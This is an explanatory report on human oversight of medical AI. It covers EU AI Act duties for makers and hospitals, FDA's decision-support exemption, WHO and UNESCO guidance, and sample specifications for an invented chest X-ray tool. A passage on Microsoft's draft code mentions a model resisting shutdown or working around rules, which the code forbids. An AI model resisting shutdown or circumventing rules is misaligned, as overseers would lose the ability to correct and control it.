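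None of the five items requires a dermatologist to approve a result before the letter goes out. A human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which the software sends routine letters by itself while a dermatologist monitors it, could meet all five. The article requires confirmation before anyone acts on a result only for remote biometric identification, such as when software picks a face out of camera footage. At least two competent people must then verify the match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The AI Act therefore does not require a human in the loop for medical AI, if that means a person approving each output.

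Approval may still be necessary for a particular product. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and an assessor could conclude that only a signature on every result is enough for, say, software that rules out cancer. Oversight can also be lighter, because the five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". This is presumably how an AI-controlled defibrillator could comply even though nobody can veto a shock as it happens.

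Some of the Act's definitions make Article 14 stricter than it looks. The article ties oversight to the system's intended purpose, which by definition includes what the maker writes in promotional and sales materials. If the maker states in the skin-lesion brochure that a dermatologist confirms every result, that arguably becomes part of the purpose for which it must design oversight. Article 14 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. A dermatologist with several hundred photographs to review will predictably start confirming some of them without looking properly. On this reading, the maker cannot simply blame the dermatologist, because it should have expected this behaviour and designed against it, perhaps by including test images with a known answer.

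### Automation bias as a legal term

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias, which appears in item (b), is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain the choice. Confirmation bias can do just as much harm, but the Act does not mention it.

The maker has to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, not to prevent it. A dermatologist who knows about the bias can still click "accept" without checking on the three-hundredth photograph of the day. An inspector would also probably struggle to prove a breach unless the maker had provided no warning or training material at all. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the way the Act divides responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. The maker bears the duty in item (b), but the hospital controls workload, staffing and time pressure.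 They question whether the law should regulate the risk of over-reliance itself, and propose that technical standards should at least refer to the research on it.

CEN and CENELEC are drafting a European standard on human oversight, which would be an obvious place for this. Until it is ready, makers have to work from the article and from national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. That guideline refers to the June 2024 version of the Act, so its dates may differ from those in the current text.

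### What the hospital has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital, as the deployer, must use the system as instructed, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the maker and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The duty to suspend use is the nearest the Act comes to human-in-command for a hospital, because somebody there must have the power to suspend the system and must exercise it when such a risk arises.

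Breaches of most of these duties are easy to recognise. A hospital would be in breach if it gave the review to a trainee who was not allowed to overrule the software, or if it deleted the logs after a month. The duty to provide "support" is less clear. Cigna's doctors had the competence and authority to reject a denial, but not the time. A regulator could reasonably argue that a hospital with a similar routine had failed to support its reviewers, though the hospital might reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources. The Act does not specify a minimum time per case, so a drafter who wants one should not rely on the law to supply it.

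Patients have only a small place in these duties. Before using high-risk AI in the workplace, an employer must inform the workers who will be subject to it. The duty to inform other people applies only when the system makes or assists decisions about them and its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people for credit or jobs. Article 26 therefore does not oblige the hospital to tell patients that software sorted their photographs, unless the system also falls under Annex III. Data protection or patients' rights law may well require the hospital to tell them. The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which would have required the hospital to consider who might be harmed, is also limited to Annex III uses.

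Article 14 does not help the older patients who gave up on the upload, because the software produced no output about them for anyone to oversee. The closest rule in Article 26 may be that a hospital must make sure its input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. The hospital controls how photographs reach the software, and if a service for all adults receives hardly any from people over 75, its data look unrepresentative. Applying the rule this way is a stretch, though, since it seems to be about feeding a system suitable data and not about who gets access to a dermatologist.

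The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which applies alongside the AI Act, is more promising. It requires makers to reduce risks from use error as far as possible, taking into account the knowledge, training and physical condition of the intended users, including lay people and people with disabilities. It doesn't use the term "human-centred", but it makes part of human-centred design legally binding. If the upload tool is part of the device, and the intended use has patients photographing their own skin, the maker has to consider patients with poor eyesight and shaky hands. If the hospital built the upload page itself, the maker may be able to argue that it isn't responsible for the page.

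### When the EU duties start

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to medical devices. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in late July. For AI in medical devices and other products listed in Annex I, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For Annex III uses, they apply from 2 December 2027. According to the recitals, the EU postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates.

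A few health AI systems could come under both annexes. For example, software for triaging emergency patients is an Annex III use and may also be a medical device. Under the Omnibus, the maker of such a product must follow the assessment procedure in device law. The earlier date is safer for planning.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products such as medical devices, if the law on those products already gives equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall. The Commission has to specify any such limits by 2 August 2027. They can affect Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the maker's oversight duty in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. The Commission could therefore reduce what makers must build in, while hospitals would still have to assign competent people to oversee the system. The Omnibus made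 a bigger change for machinery, moving it out of the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, while medical devices stayed in that group.

If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without additional obligations unless the design changes significantly. So skin-lesion software launched in July 2028 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while a competitor launched that September would have to comply immediately. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the Act as adopted in 2024 required compliance by 2 August 2030. A hospital buying software in the next two years should probably ask for the five abilities in its contract rather than wait for the law to require them.

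Makers and hospitals must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among the people who operate AI for them, taking into account their training, the setting and the people on whom they will use the system. The Omnibus softened this duty, so makers and hospitals no longer have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A hospital that offered its dermatologists no training would probably be in breach, but one that offered a course that had little effect would probably not.

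### When a reviewing clinician takes software out of FDA's reach

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps to decide whether FDA regulates the software in the first place. Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device in December 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, to leave out certain software functions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the part that concerns decision support. To escape device regulation under this exemption, a function must meet four conditions:

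1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a device that acquires signals. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out this condition.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
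3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* gives the wording of this condition and the one before it.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

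The software that warns a physician against prescribing oral steroids to a diabetic patient analyses the patient's record, not an image, and addresses its advice to a physician. It could well be exempt if it also displays the diabetes diagnosis, the proposed drug and the evidence that steroids raise blood sugar, so that the physician can check the reasoning. The skin-lesion software fails the first condition because it analyses photographs, so it is not exempt even if a dermatologist reviews its output. Software that reads mammograms fails for the same reason. Tools for patients and carers are generally devices too, according to an overview of the guidance by the training provider CITI Program. These tools have no professional user to review their advice.

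The fourth condition concerns what the maker intends and what the software makes possible. Although it resembles a human-in-the-loop requirement, it does not oblige any physician to review anything. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the agency expects the software to provide, among other things, relevant information about the patient and anything known or unknown that the physician should take into account. The firm advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labelling and a transparent interface. This is sensible advice and might produce better software, but a maker could do all this and still sell to a clinic where physicians have thirty seconds per patient and never open the explanation. If anyone were in breach, it would be the maker, for selling a device without FDA authorisation after wrongly judging it exempt.

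FDA revised its reading of the four conditions on 6 January 2026. Critics had complained that the previous version, from 2022, discouraged new products by adding conditions with arguably no basis in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the current chairman of the Senate's health committee among them. The most important change here is that, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), FDA will now ease enforcement of device requirements for certain software that gives a physician one recommendation instead of several options.

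Easing enforcement is weaker than an exemption because the product may still legally be a device, and a later commissioner could decide to enforce the rules without asking Congress. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without seeking public comment. They add that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. FDA addressed generative AI separately in a discussion paper, which this report covers later when it considers when a clinician must review every output.

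The law treats software under this exemption somewhat like a textbook, which does not need FDA approval because a physician reads it, compares it with the patient and remains answerable for the treatment. That argument is reasonable for the steroid warning, which a physician can check in a few seconds. It is weaker for a model that weighs hundreds of entries in a patient's record and displays the five that supposedly mattered most. The physician can read those five but cannot tell whether they explain the recommendation. AMIA's doubts about clinicians overruling an algorithm at the bedside are especially relevant here, because the product may have had no regulatory review before use.

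In Europe, the maker must comply with device regulation and also provide for review by a clinician. Under the American exemption, the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's. A buyer who reads "supports independent review by the clinician" in an American brochure should therefore ask whether FDA has assessed the product, because the phrase may be the maker's explanation of why it hasn't.

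### What WHO and UNESCO ask for in health

The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, have both published positions that include reviewing AI outputs and involving patients. These positions don't create duties that a patient could enforce against a hospital.

The first of the six principles in WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) is to protect human autonomy. WHO takes this to mean that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. The amount of oversight needed may depend on the risk, but oversight should always be meaningful. People might decide whether to use AI for a particular decision, and clinicians should be able to override it. WHO also suggests that, where appropriate, software could rank several options instead of making a single decision. FDA's 2026 revision,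 by contrast, eased the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. That is reasonable when only one treatment makes sense, because adding bad options doesn't help, but a ranked list lets the physician compare alternatives.

On responsibility, WHO proposes "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate the technology during development and deployment, and professionals, patients and designers discuss where human supervision is critical. This is more useful than a general call for oversight because it gives patients a say in where review should take place. In the skin-lesion service, patients might have asked for someone to follow up with people who started an upload but never finished it, which dermatologists would probably not think to do.

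UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under its section on health, governments should ensure that people always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI may assist. This is human-in-the-loop in the approval sense, and it is much stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act. Under the same section, governments should include professionals, patients, carers or service users as experts in the team that develops an algorithm, which is human-centred design. UNESCO uses neither label for these recommendations, so a search for the labels would miss both.

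The recommendation is addressed to governments, which apply it voluntarily, so products that seem to conflict with it can still be sold. In 2022, ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the European CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. It issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal, with no radiologist reading them. On a plain reading, this conflicts with UNESCO's position on final decisions, unless a report of "nothing abnormal" isn't a diagnosis. A ministry or hospital that wants UNESCO's rule has to write it into its own law or contract, and decide whether it wants to forbid such products.

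### Two earlier criticisms, and what followed

Researchers had criticised both kinds of policy language before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches, because people are generally poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and at correcting it. He added that the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt such an algorithm, cite the official who reviews its output as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

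Green wanted institutions to bear the burden instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency went ahead. The surveyed policies concern governments, so the findings do not necessarily apply to a dermatologist, who knows the subject better than a benefits officer knows statistics. Green's point about blame, however, also applies to hospitals.

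The AI Act matches some of this advice. It names automation bias, requires oversight to be effective, and makes hospitals assign oversight to people with training and authority. The maker has to demonstrate compliance before sale, so an assessor may ask for evidence that the oversight works. But the Act stops short of Green's main proposal, because it contains no general requirement for hospitals to justify publicly why they need the software. The American exemption is even further from Green's proposal, because the prospect of human review can remove the need for an outside assessment.

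*Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids et al., 2023) criticises policy documents for using "human-centric" mainly to mean respect for fundamental rights. Sigfrids and colleagues consider such respect necessary but not enough for technology to improve people's lives. They also find the term too ambiguous for officials to know how to put it into practice. They propose looking beyond the individual user to communities and society, and including the public in decisions about AI.

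The Act supports the complaint that "human-centric" is ambiguous. Article 3 defines dozens of terms, including "deployer" and "intended purpose", but not "human-centric". Article 1 also places the term next to fundamental rights, much as Sigfrids and colleagues described. The ambiguity is not very serious for someone drafting a requirement, because the enforceable duties do not depend on the word. It is more serious for the patients who could not use the upload, because none of the Act's duties for medical devices clearly requires the inclusive decision-making that Sigfrids and colleagues wanted, which might have kept the route through the family doctor open.

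### Two recent statements from outside medicine

Calls for human control have become louder in 2026, mostly because of worries about very capable AI, not hospitals. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced his remarks, says the concern is that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

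Burnham wants international agreement on four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it. The first guardrail, on control, resembles human-on-the-loop and the last is closer to human-centred AI, but neither requires a doctor to approve a diagnosis.

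For now, the prime minister's statement is a call for an agreement and binds nobody. Britain plans to pursue a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and its AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The statement was about controlling the most advanced AI, which matters to anyone quoting it in a hospital policy. A separate National Commission is looking at how Britain should regulate AI in health care.

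Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, made public on 14 September 2026, is a company rulebook that sets behavioural boundaries for Microsoft's in-house models, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). Microsoft has put the draft out for public consultation on Microsoft AI's website.

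Much of Microsoft's draft "humanist" AI code is about control, though the word sounds related to "human-centred". *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements are fairly precise, and a tester could check whether a model meets them. They govern only the model's behaviour, and do not require a hospital to have a clinician review the model's output or to ask patients whether they can use it. A model that resisted shutdown would breach Microsoft's own code, but a hospital would have a claim only if its contract with Microsoft or another supplier included the rule.

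## Writing a specification for a medical AI system

A hospital that wants reviews to last a minimum time, or patients to have a say, cannot count on the EU AI Act to require it. The hospital has to write such requirements into a specification, the document that sets out what a system and the people working with it must do. The wording will differ a good deal depending on whether the author has human-in-the-loop or human-centred AI in mind.

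Consider an invented tool that reads 10,000 chest X-rays a year at one hospital, which takes them for its own wards and clinics and for family doctors. Of these, 500 show a significant abnormality, such as a possible tumour. The tool labels each X-ray "abnormal" or "normal", and it wrongly labels 10% of the abnormal ones, or 50 a year, as "normal". It also raises an unspecified number of false alarms.

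Suppose the hospital's first draft reads, "The system shall be human-centred and shall keep a qualified human in the loop." A supplier could claim to comply if the screen had large, clear buttons and a tired junior doctor approved a hundred labels at the end of each shift without opening a single image.

### Putting a radiologist in the loop

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the legitimacy of clinical AI, argues that institutions should specify human oversight instead of presuming it. They should define who reviews a decision, when, with what information and authority to override it, and how they document the review. This table adds a sixth question, how long the reviewer has, and its answers are one possible specification for the invented tool.

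| Question | Vague draft | Checkable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | "A qualified professional" | A radiologist whom the hospital allows to report chest X-rays unsupervised |
| At what point? | "Before clinical use" | Before the label or the report leaves the radiology department; the software never releases an unsigned report |
| What do they see? | "All relevant information" | The full-size film, the patient's earlier chest films, the reason for the referral, and the label with the area that triggered it |
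| How long do they have? | "Sufficient time" | An average of three minutes per film, so the rota allows no more than 20 films an hour |
| What may they do? | "Override where appropriate" | Change the label, ask for a second reader or a new film, or report without the software, all without anyone's permission |
| What does the log contain? | "A full audit trail" | The reviewer's name, when they opened the film and when they signed, the software version, the label, the final report and the reason for any change |

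An inspector could check most of this specification from the rota, the log and a few trial films, but following it still might not produce a useful review. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in 2026 that a clinician's involvement is not meaningful oversight by itself. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment*, which summarises their article, lists their four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene.

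Knowing which kinds of abnormality the software misses helps a radiologist more than knowing only that it misses 10% of them. If most of the missed films show small nodules partly hidden behind the heart, the radiologist can look there whenever the software labels a film normal. The specification could therefore require the supplier to break down the misses by type of abnormality, and to do so again after every update. It could also require each radiologist to go through 20 films that the software got wrong before starting work with it.

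The specification needs to state how long a radiologist should spend on each film, because the word "review" could describe very different amounts of time. At 30 seconds a film, reviewing 10,000 films takes about 83 hours a year, or roughly two working weeks. At three minutes a film, it takes 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks. At the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial, a radiologist could finish the year's films in three hours and twenty minutes. The three minutes in the table is a placeholder, and the hospital should time its own radiologists on a sample of films before choosing a figure.

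The number also helps reveal a common weakness in the case for buying such a tool. A supplier may assume a 30-second glance when estimating savings but a careful three-minute reading when estimating safety, and the hospital cannot have both. If its radiologists already read a film in three minutes without the software, a full review at that pace saves no reading time. Cutting the time may also weaken the review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review (a survey of the existing research on a subject), lists time pressure among the factors that can make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

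A hospital might try to save time by reviewing only the films that the software labels abnormal. This would weed out false alarms but catch none of the 50 misses, because the software labels them all normal. To find them, a radiologist has to look through as many as 9,550 films labelled normal, of which about one in 190 shows an abnormality. Testing is needed to find out how many of the 50 a radiologist would catch, and the specification shouldn't assume that it is all of them.

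**Authority.** The table lets the radiologist change a label without permission, but a hospital can undermine this without changing the specification. If managers circulate a monthly ranking of how often each radiologist disagrees with the software, some will stop disagreeing. *Beyond Automation* says that a formally human-in-the-loop process may stay "substantively machine-led" if clinicians lack time, authority, training and a route for escalating problems. A drafter can add that the hospital will not set targets for agreement with the software or use disagreement rates to assess individual staff.

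**Practical ability to intervene.** A correction only helps if it arrives before someone acts on the label. Suppose the software sends its label to the emergency department immediately, and the radiologist corrects it four hours later, after the patient has gone home. The radiologist had the authority to overrule the software but could not do so in time. In the table, the label therefore stays inside the radiology department until someone signs. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. The hospital could test this by running the service without the software for half a day twice a year.

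Van de Sande and colleagues give these conditions a second, slightly broader set of names, which *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and effective opportunities for intervention. "Cognitive space" seems a better term than "time", because a radiologist who has three minutes for a film but spends two of them on the telephone has only one minute to read it. A rota cannot guarantee cognitive space, but it can schedule review sessions in which somebody else answers the telephone.

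### Starting from the people the service is for

The human-centred specification starts with how the X-ray service runs before anyone buys software. ISO divides human-centred design into four activities: understanding and specifying the context of use, specifying user requirements, producing designs that meet those requirements, and evaluating the designs against them. Designers repeat these activities as they learn more, because many needs become clear only once people have a design to react to.

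The context of use is the combination of users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment, including the social and organisational environment. A separate standard, ISO 25063, provides a framework and consistent terms for describing it. For the invented tool, the hospital might follow 50 abnormal films from the X-ray room to the patient. Suppose it finds that a typical film waits one day for a radiologist, and that the report then waits nine days for a family doctor to open it. Reading films faster could shorten the patient's ten-day wait by one day at most. The software would then mainly reduce the radiology department's backlog, which may be worth doing, but most of the patients' delay would remain because it comes from reports waiting for family doctors to open them.

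Observing the setting can also reveal work the software would create. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather, 2025) describes a Google Health study of software for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. The software rejected many images as too poor to assess, although human readers could have screened them. Staff had more work and more stress, and patients waited longer. In the invented hospital, every 1% of films the software rejected would leave 100 films a year for somebody to deal with, so the specification has to name who will do it.

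The next step is to specify what users and others need, which includes working out which patients could lose from the change. A miss rate of 10% is an average, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that chest X-ray software has performed unequally across groups of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 500 abnormal films come from patients too frail to leave their beds, and that the software misses 20 of those films and 30 of the other 400. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but it is 20% for the frail patients and 7.5% for everyone else.

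A radiologist who reviews one film at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern, so someone has to add up the results by group. Abulibdeh et al. (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer similarly misses harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. A hundred films is also a small sample. With 20 misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, so the hospital may need to pool its results with other hospitals' before it can say whether the software meets a limit for frail patients.

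The supplier should also disclose which patients' images it used to train the software, and who labelled them. *Human-Centered Design to Address Biases in Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 56 studies that developed software for skin cancer. In 20 of them, the labelling did not meet the accepted standard for confirming the disease, and the studies often left out patients' skin tone or race. A hospital cannot fix such gaps after buying a product, but it can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not disclose this information.

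Chen and colleagues would involve many people, including design specialists, ethicists, lawyers, frontline staff, managers, communication scientists, patients and members of the community. A hospital buying a single tool is unlikely to assemble all of them. For the X-ray tool, the most useful people to consult are probably radiologists, radiographers, family doctors, the clerks who book follow-up scans, and patients, including some who have had X-rays in bed. ISO asks that the people involved reflect the range of intended users, so a group of retired engineers from the hospital's patient panel would not be enough.

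People who never operate the software may have the most to contribute to its specification. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, describes CheXplain, a tool for analysing chest X-rays whose developers surveyed referring physicians to find out what explanations they needed. In the invented hospital, family doctors might ask for a plain first line such as "Needs a CT scan within two weeks", which a radiologist would have little reason to think of.

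Patients may instead ask for a choice about whether AI is used in their care. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant wanted to be able "to opt in or opt out at any time". Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, points out that a right to refuse means little without a clinically reasonable alternative, but accepts that explanations and choices may have to give way in an emergency. The X-ray service could offer an alternative with little extra work. If 2% of patients declined, radiologists would read 200 films a year without the software, which would take ten hours at three minutes per film.

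These needs lead to a second set of requirements. The figures are again invented, and a real hospital would have to set its own before launch, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result.

| Question | Vague draft | Checkable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose problem does it solve? | "Improves patient care" | Patients hear about a significant abnormality within five days of the X-ray, down from ten |
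| Which patients could lose? | "Fair to all groups" | The supplier and the hospital report the miss rate for bedside films separately; above 12%, the software stops reading them |
| Can a patient decline? | "Respects patient choice" | Except in emergencies, a radiologist reads the film without the software, within the same time limit |
| What happens to workload? | "Reduces the burden on staff" | Overtime and the waiting time for CT scans stay at or below the level of the three months before launch |
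| Who was consulted? | "Co-designed with stakeholders" | A record lists who took part, what they asked for, what the hospital changed and why it refused the rest |

The CT requirement is there because, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin note, a technically correct recommendation may still do harm if it overwhelms the capacity for referrals. If the software finds more suspicious shadows than the scanner can follow up, patients with tumours wait behind patients with harmless scars. Their paper pairs each measure with a criterion for escalation and a response. When a service runs out of capacity, for example, it might adjust the software's threshold, add staff, or limit the software to fewer kinds of patient.

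The record of consultation is the only one of these requirements that shows whether consultation had any effect. A hospital can hold four workshops and change nothing. The record might show, for example, that family doctors asked for a plain first line and that the next version of the report had one. A good reason for refusing a request also shows that the request was considered. ISO includes resolving trade-offs between users' requirements among its activities, and some trade-offs are unavoidable, since family doctors may want fewer alerts while patients want every doubtful shadow followed up.

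Designers can start testing before any software exists, because a prototype can be as simple as a sketch. The hospital could show family doctors a paper report and ask what they would do next. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes a more elaborate process, in which developers reviewed ISO standards and the research literature, built mock-ups of an interface that explains advice on ventilator settings, and collected feedback from clinicians to guide the next round of design.

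### Adding the medical usability standard

Because ISO's standard leaves out the detail on safety, makers of medical devices use one from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), part 1 of IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), known as IEC 62366-1. It sets out a process called usability engineering, which aims to find and reduce use errors, meaning mistakes that people make in operating a device. For the invented tool, the maker would go through roughly these steps:

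1. Describe the users and the setting. A radiologist reads films in a dim room at night, with frequent interruptions.
2. Identify features of the interface that affect safety, and the errors they could lead to. A green "normal" label sits next to the "sign" button, so a radiologist may sign without enlarging the film.
3. Identify the hazards and write scenarios in which an error could cause harm. In one, a radiologist signs off a film with a missed tumour, and the patient starts treatment months late.
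4. Choose the scenarios for the final test, specify the interface and plan how to evaluate it.
5. Design and build the interface, testing early versions to find weaknesses. The standard calls this formative evaluation.
6. Test the finished interface for objective evidence that people can use it safely. This is summative evaluation.

Summative evaluation turns "easy to use safely" into a test that a maker can fail. The maker could give 15 radiologists a session of 100 films, including five that show tumours but that the software has labelled normal, and record who signs those five without enlarging them. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, a 2020 amendment also requires makers to analyse difficulties that did not end in an error. One kind is the "close call", in which a radiologist is about to sign but notices the tumour and stops.

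Makers can base the scenarios on reported incidents instead of inventing them. For *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring*, researchers used incident reports from 2021 to 2023 in an FDA database, about devices in the same product class, to write the scenarios for a summative test with anaesthetists. Some dangerous tasks are also easy to overlook because they come before the device does anything. *Operational Validity in Decentralized Molecular Point-of-Care Diagnostics* gives examples from rapid laboratory tests, such as measuring out the sample and seating the cartridge correctly. With X-rays, the equivalent might be attaching the film to the right patient's record.

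An American hospital may be able to ask a device's maker for its human factors test results. On 29 May 2026, FDA issued final guidance on the human factors information that makers should include when they apply to sell a device. According to Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, the agency first looks for critical tasks, roughly those where a mistake could cause serious harm. If a new device has any, the maker may need to submit test results, depending on how long people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is and how good the existing safeguards are. Lenz expects FDA's reviewers to ask for the results even when a maker believes the guidance does not require them. A hospital could require the same results as a condition of purchase.

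A drafter should check how the maker classifies careless review. IEC 62366-1 does not require makers to assess or reduce the risks of "abnormal use", which covers deliberate acts or omissions, such as reckless use, that better interface design could not reasonably prevent. A maker might put a radiologist who signs films without opening them in this category and leave the behaviour out of its tests. The specification can address this by requiring the maker to test the interface at the hospital's intended pace of use, even if that is 120 films an hour.

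### What each version leaves out

The two specifications mostly cover different failures.

| What goes wrong | Human-in-the-loop specification | Human-centred specification |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels a film with a tumour "normal" | A named radiologist has to look at the film before the report goes out | **Left out:** it limits the miss rate for bedside films, but nobody has to look at this film |
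| The software misses far more on bedside films | **Left out:** each radiologist sees one film at a time | The miss rate for bedside films has its own limit |
| The hospital gives radiologists 30 seconds a film | The rota breaks the limit of 20 films an hour | **Left out:** overtime may even fall |
| A family doctor leaves the report unopened for nine days | **Left out:** the review ends with the signature | The five-day limit runs until the patient hears |
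| Follow-up scans overwhelm the CT department | **Left out** | The waiting time for CT scans breaks its limit |

A hospital could adopt both specifications in the table in full, but both need staff time. Reviewing films for three minutes instead of 30 seconds would take about 417 extra staff hours a year. The same hours would give each of the 500 patients with an abnormal film 50 minutes of help with telephone calls, following up with the family doctor and booking the scan. A drafter who thinks only about the loop would probably not notice this choice. Which option would help more patients depends on how many extra tumours the longer review would find and how many patients are now lost to follow-up after a correct report. The hospital in the example doesn't yet know either number.

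Neither version easily covers failures of the software itself. A radiologist can report without the software, but somebody still has to notice that it has stopped, find the waiting films and put them in the ordinary queue. The half-day practice runs are meant to show whether staff can do this. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, covers the related problem of scans the software can't handle. There, uncertain cases go to manual review, and a user who sees a poor image or an implausible result passes the case to a radiologist and documents the reason. The X-ray tool could use the same rule, as long as the hospital counts these films when it plans the radiologists' hours.

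### How well established the human-centred methods are

Whoever wrote the example chose the questions in the human-centred table. Someone else might have asked about privacy or the training of junior radiologists, and used different methods to find out what people needed. The research literature gives little help in choosing. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (Bevilacqua, Bailoni and colleagues, 2025), a scoping review in JMIR Human Factors, searched three databases for work from 2018 to October 2023. Of the 1,035 records retrieved, 14 studies met the criteria, six of them in health. Only eight of the 14 described a design method. Three of these used human-centred design methods and two used personas, which are invented profiles of typical users.

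No study in the review allowed a comparison between techniques, so a hospital cannot learn from them whether a workshop with patients uncovers more problems than ten interviews, or whether personas help at all. Bevilacqua and colleagues conclude that the principles of human-centred AI are often vague and hard to implement, and that the field lacks standard methods. *Requirement analysis for an AI-based AR assistance system for surgical tools* similarly reports that nobody has systematically compared the many ways of involving users in design.

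The small number of studies probably understates how much of this work is done, because the reviewers were looking for research on human-centred AI as an approach to design. If a company tested its X-ray software under IEC 62366-1 and sent the results to a regulator, that work would not appear in the databases, and the company might never have used the term "human-centred AI". The review is stronger evidence that the methods lack a common standard than that few people use them.

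A usability engineer could reply that the standard methods already exist. IEC 62366-1 sets out what makers should do and in what order, and *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* describes its methods as transferable across types of device. Makers compare the risks they find with acceptability criteria they set beforehand. FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), updated in August, also recommends such a process. On this view, people who find human-centred AI vague haven't read the standards that device makers have followed for years.

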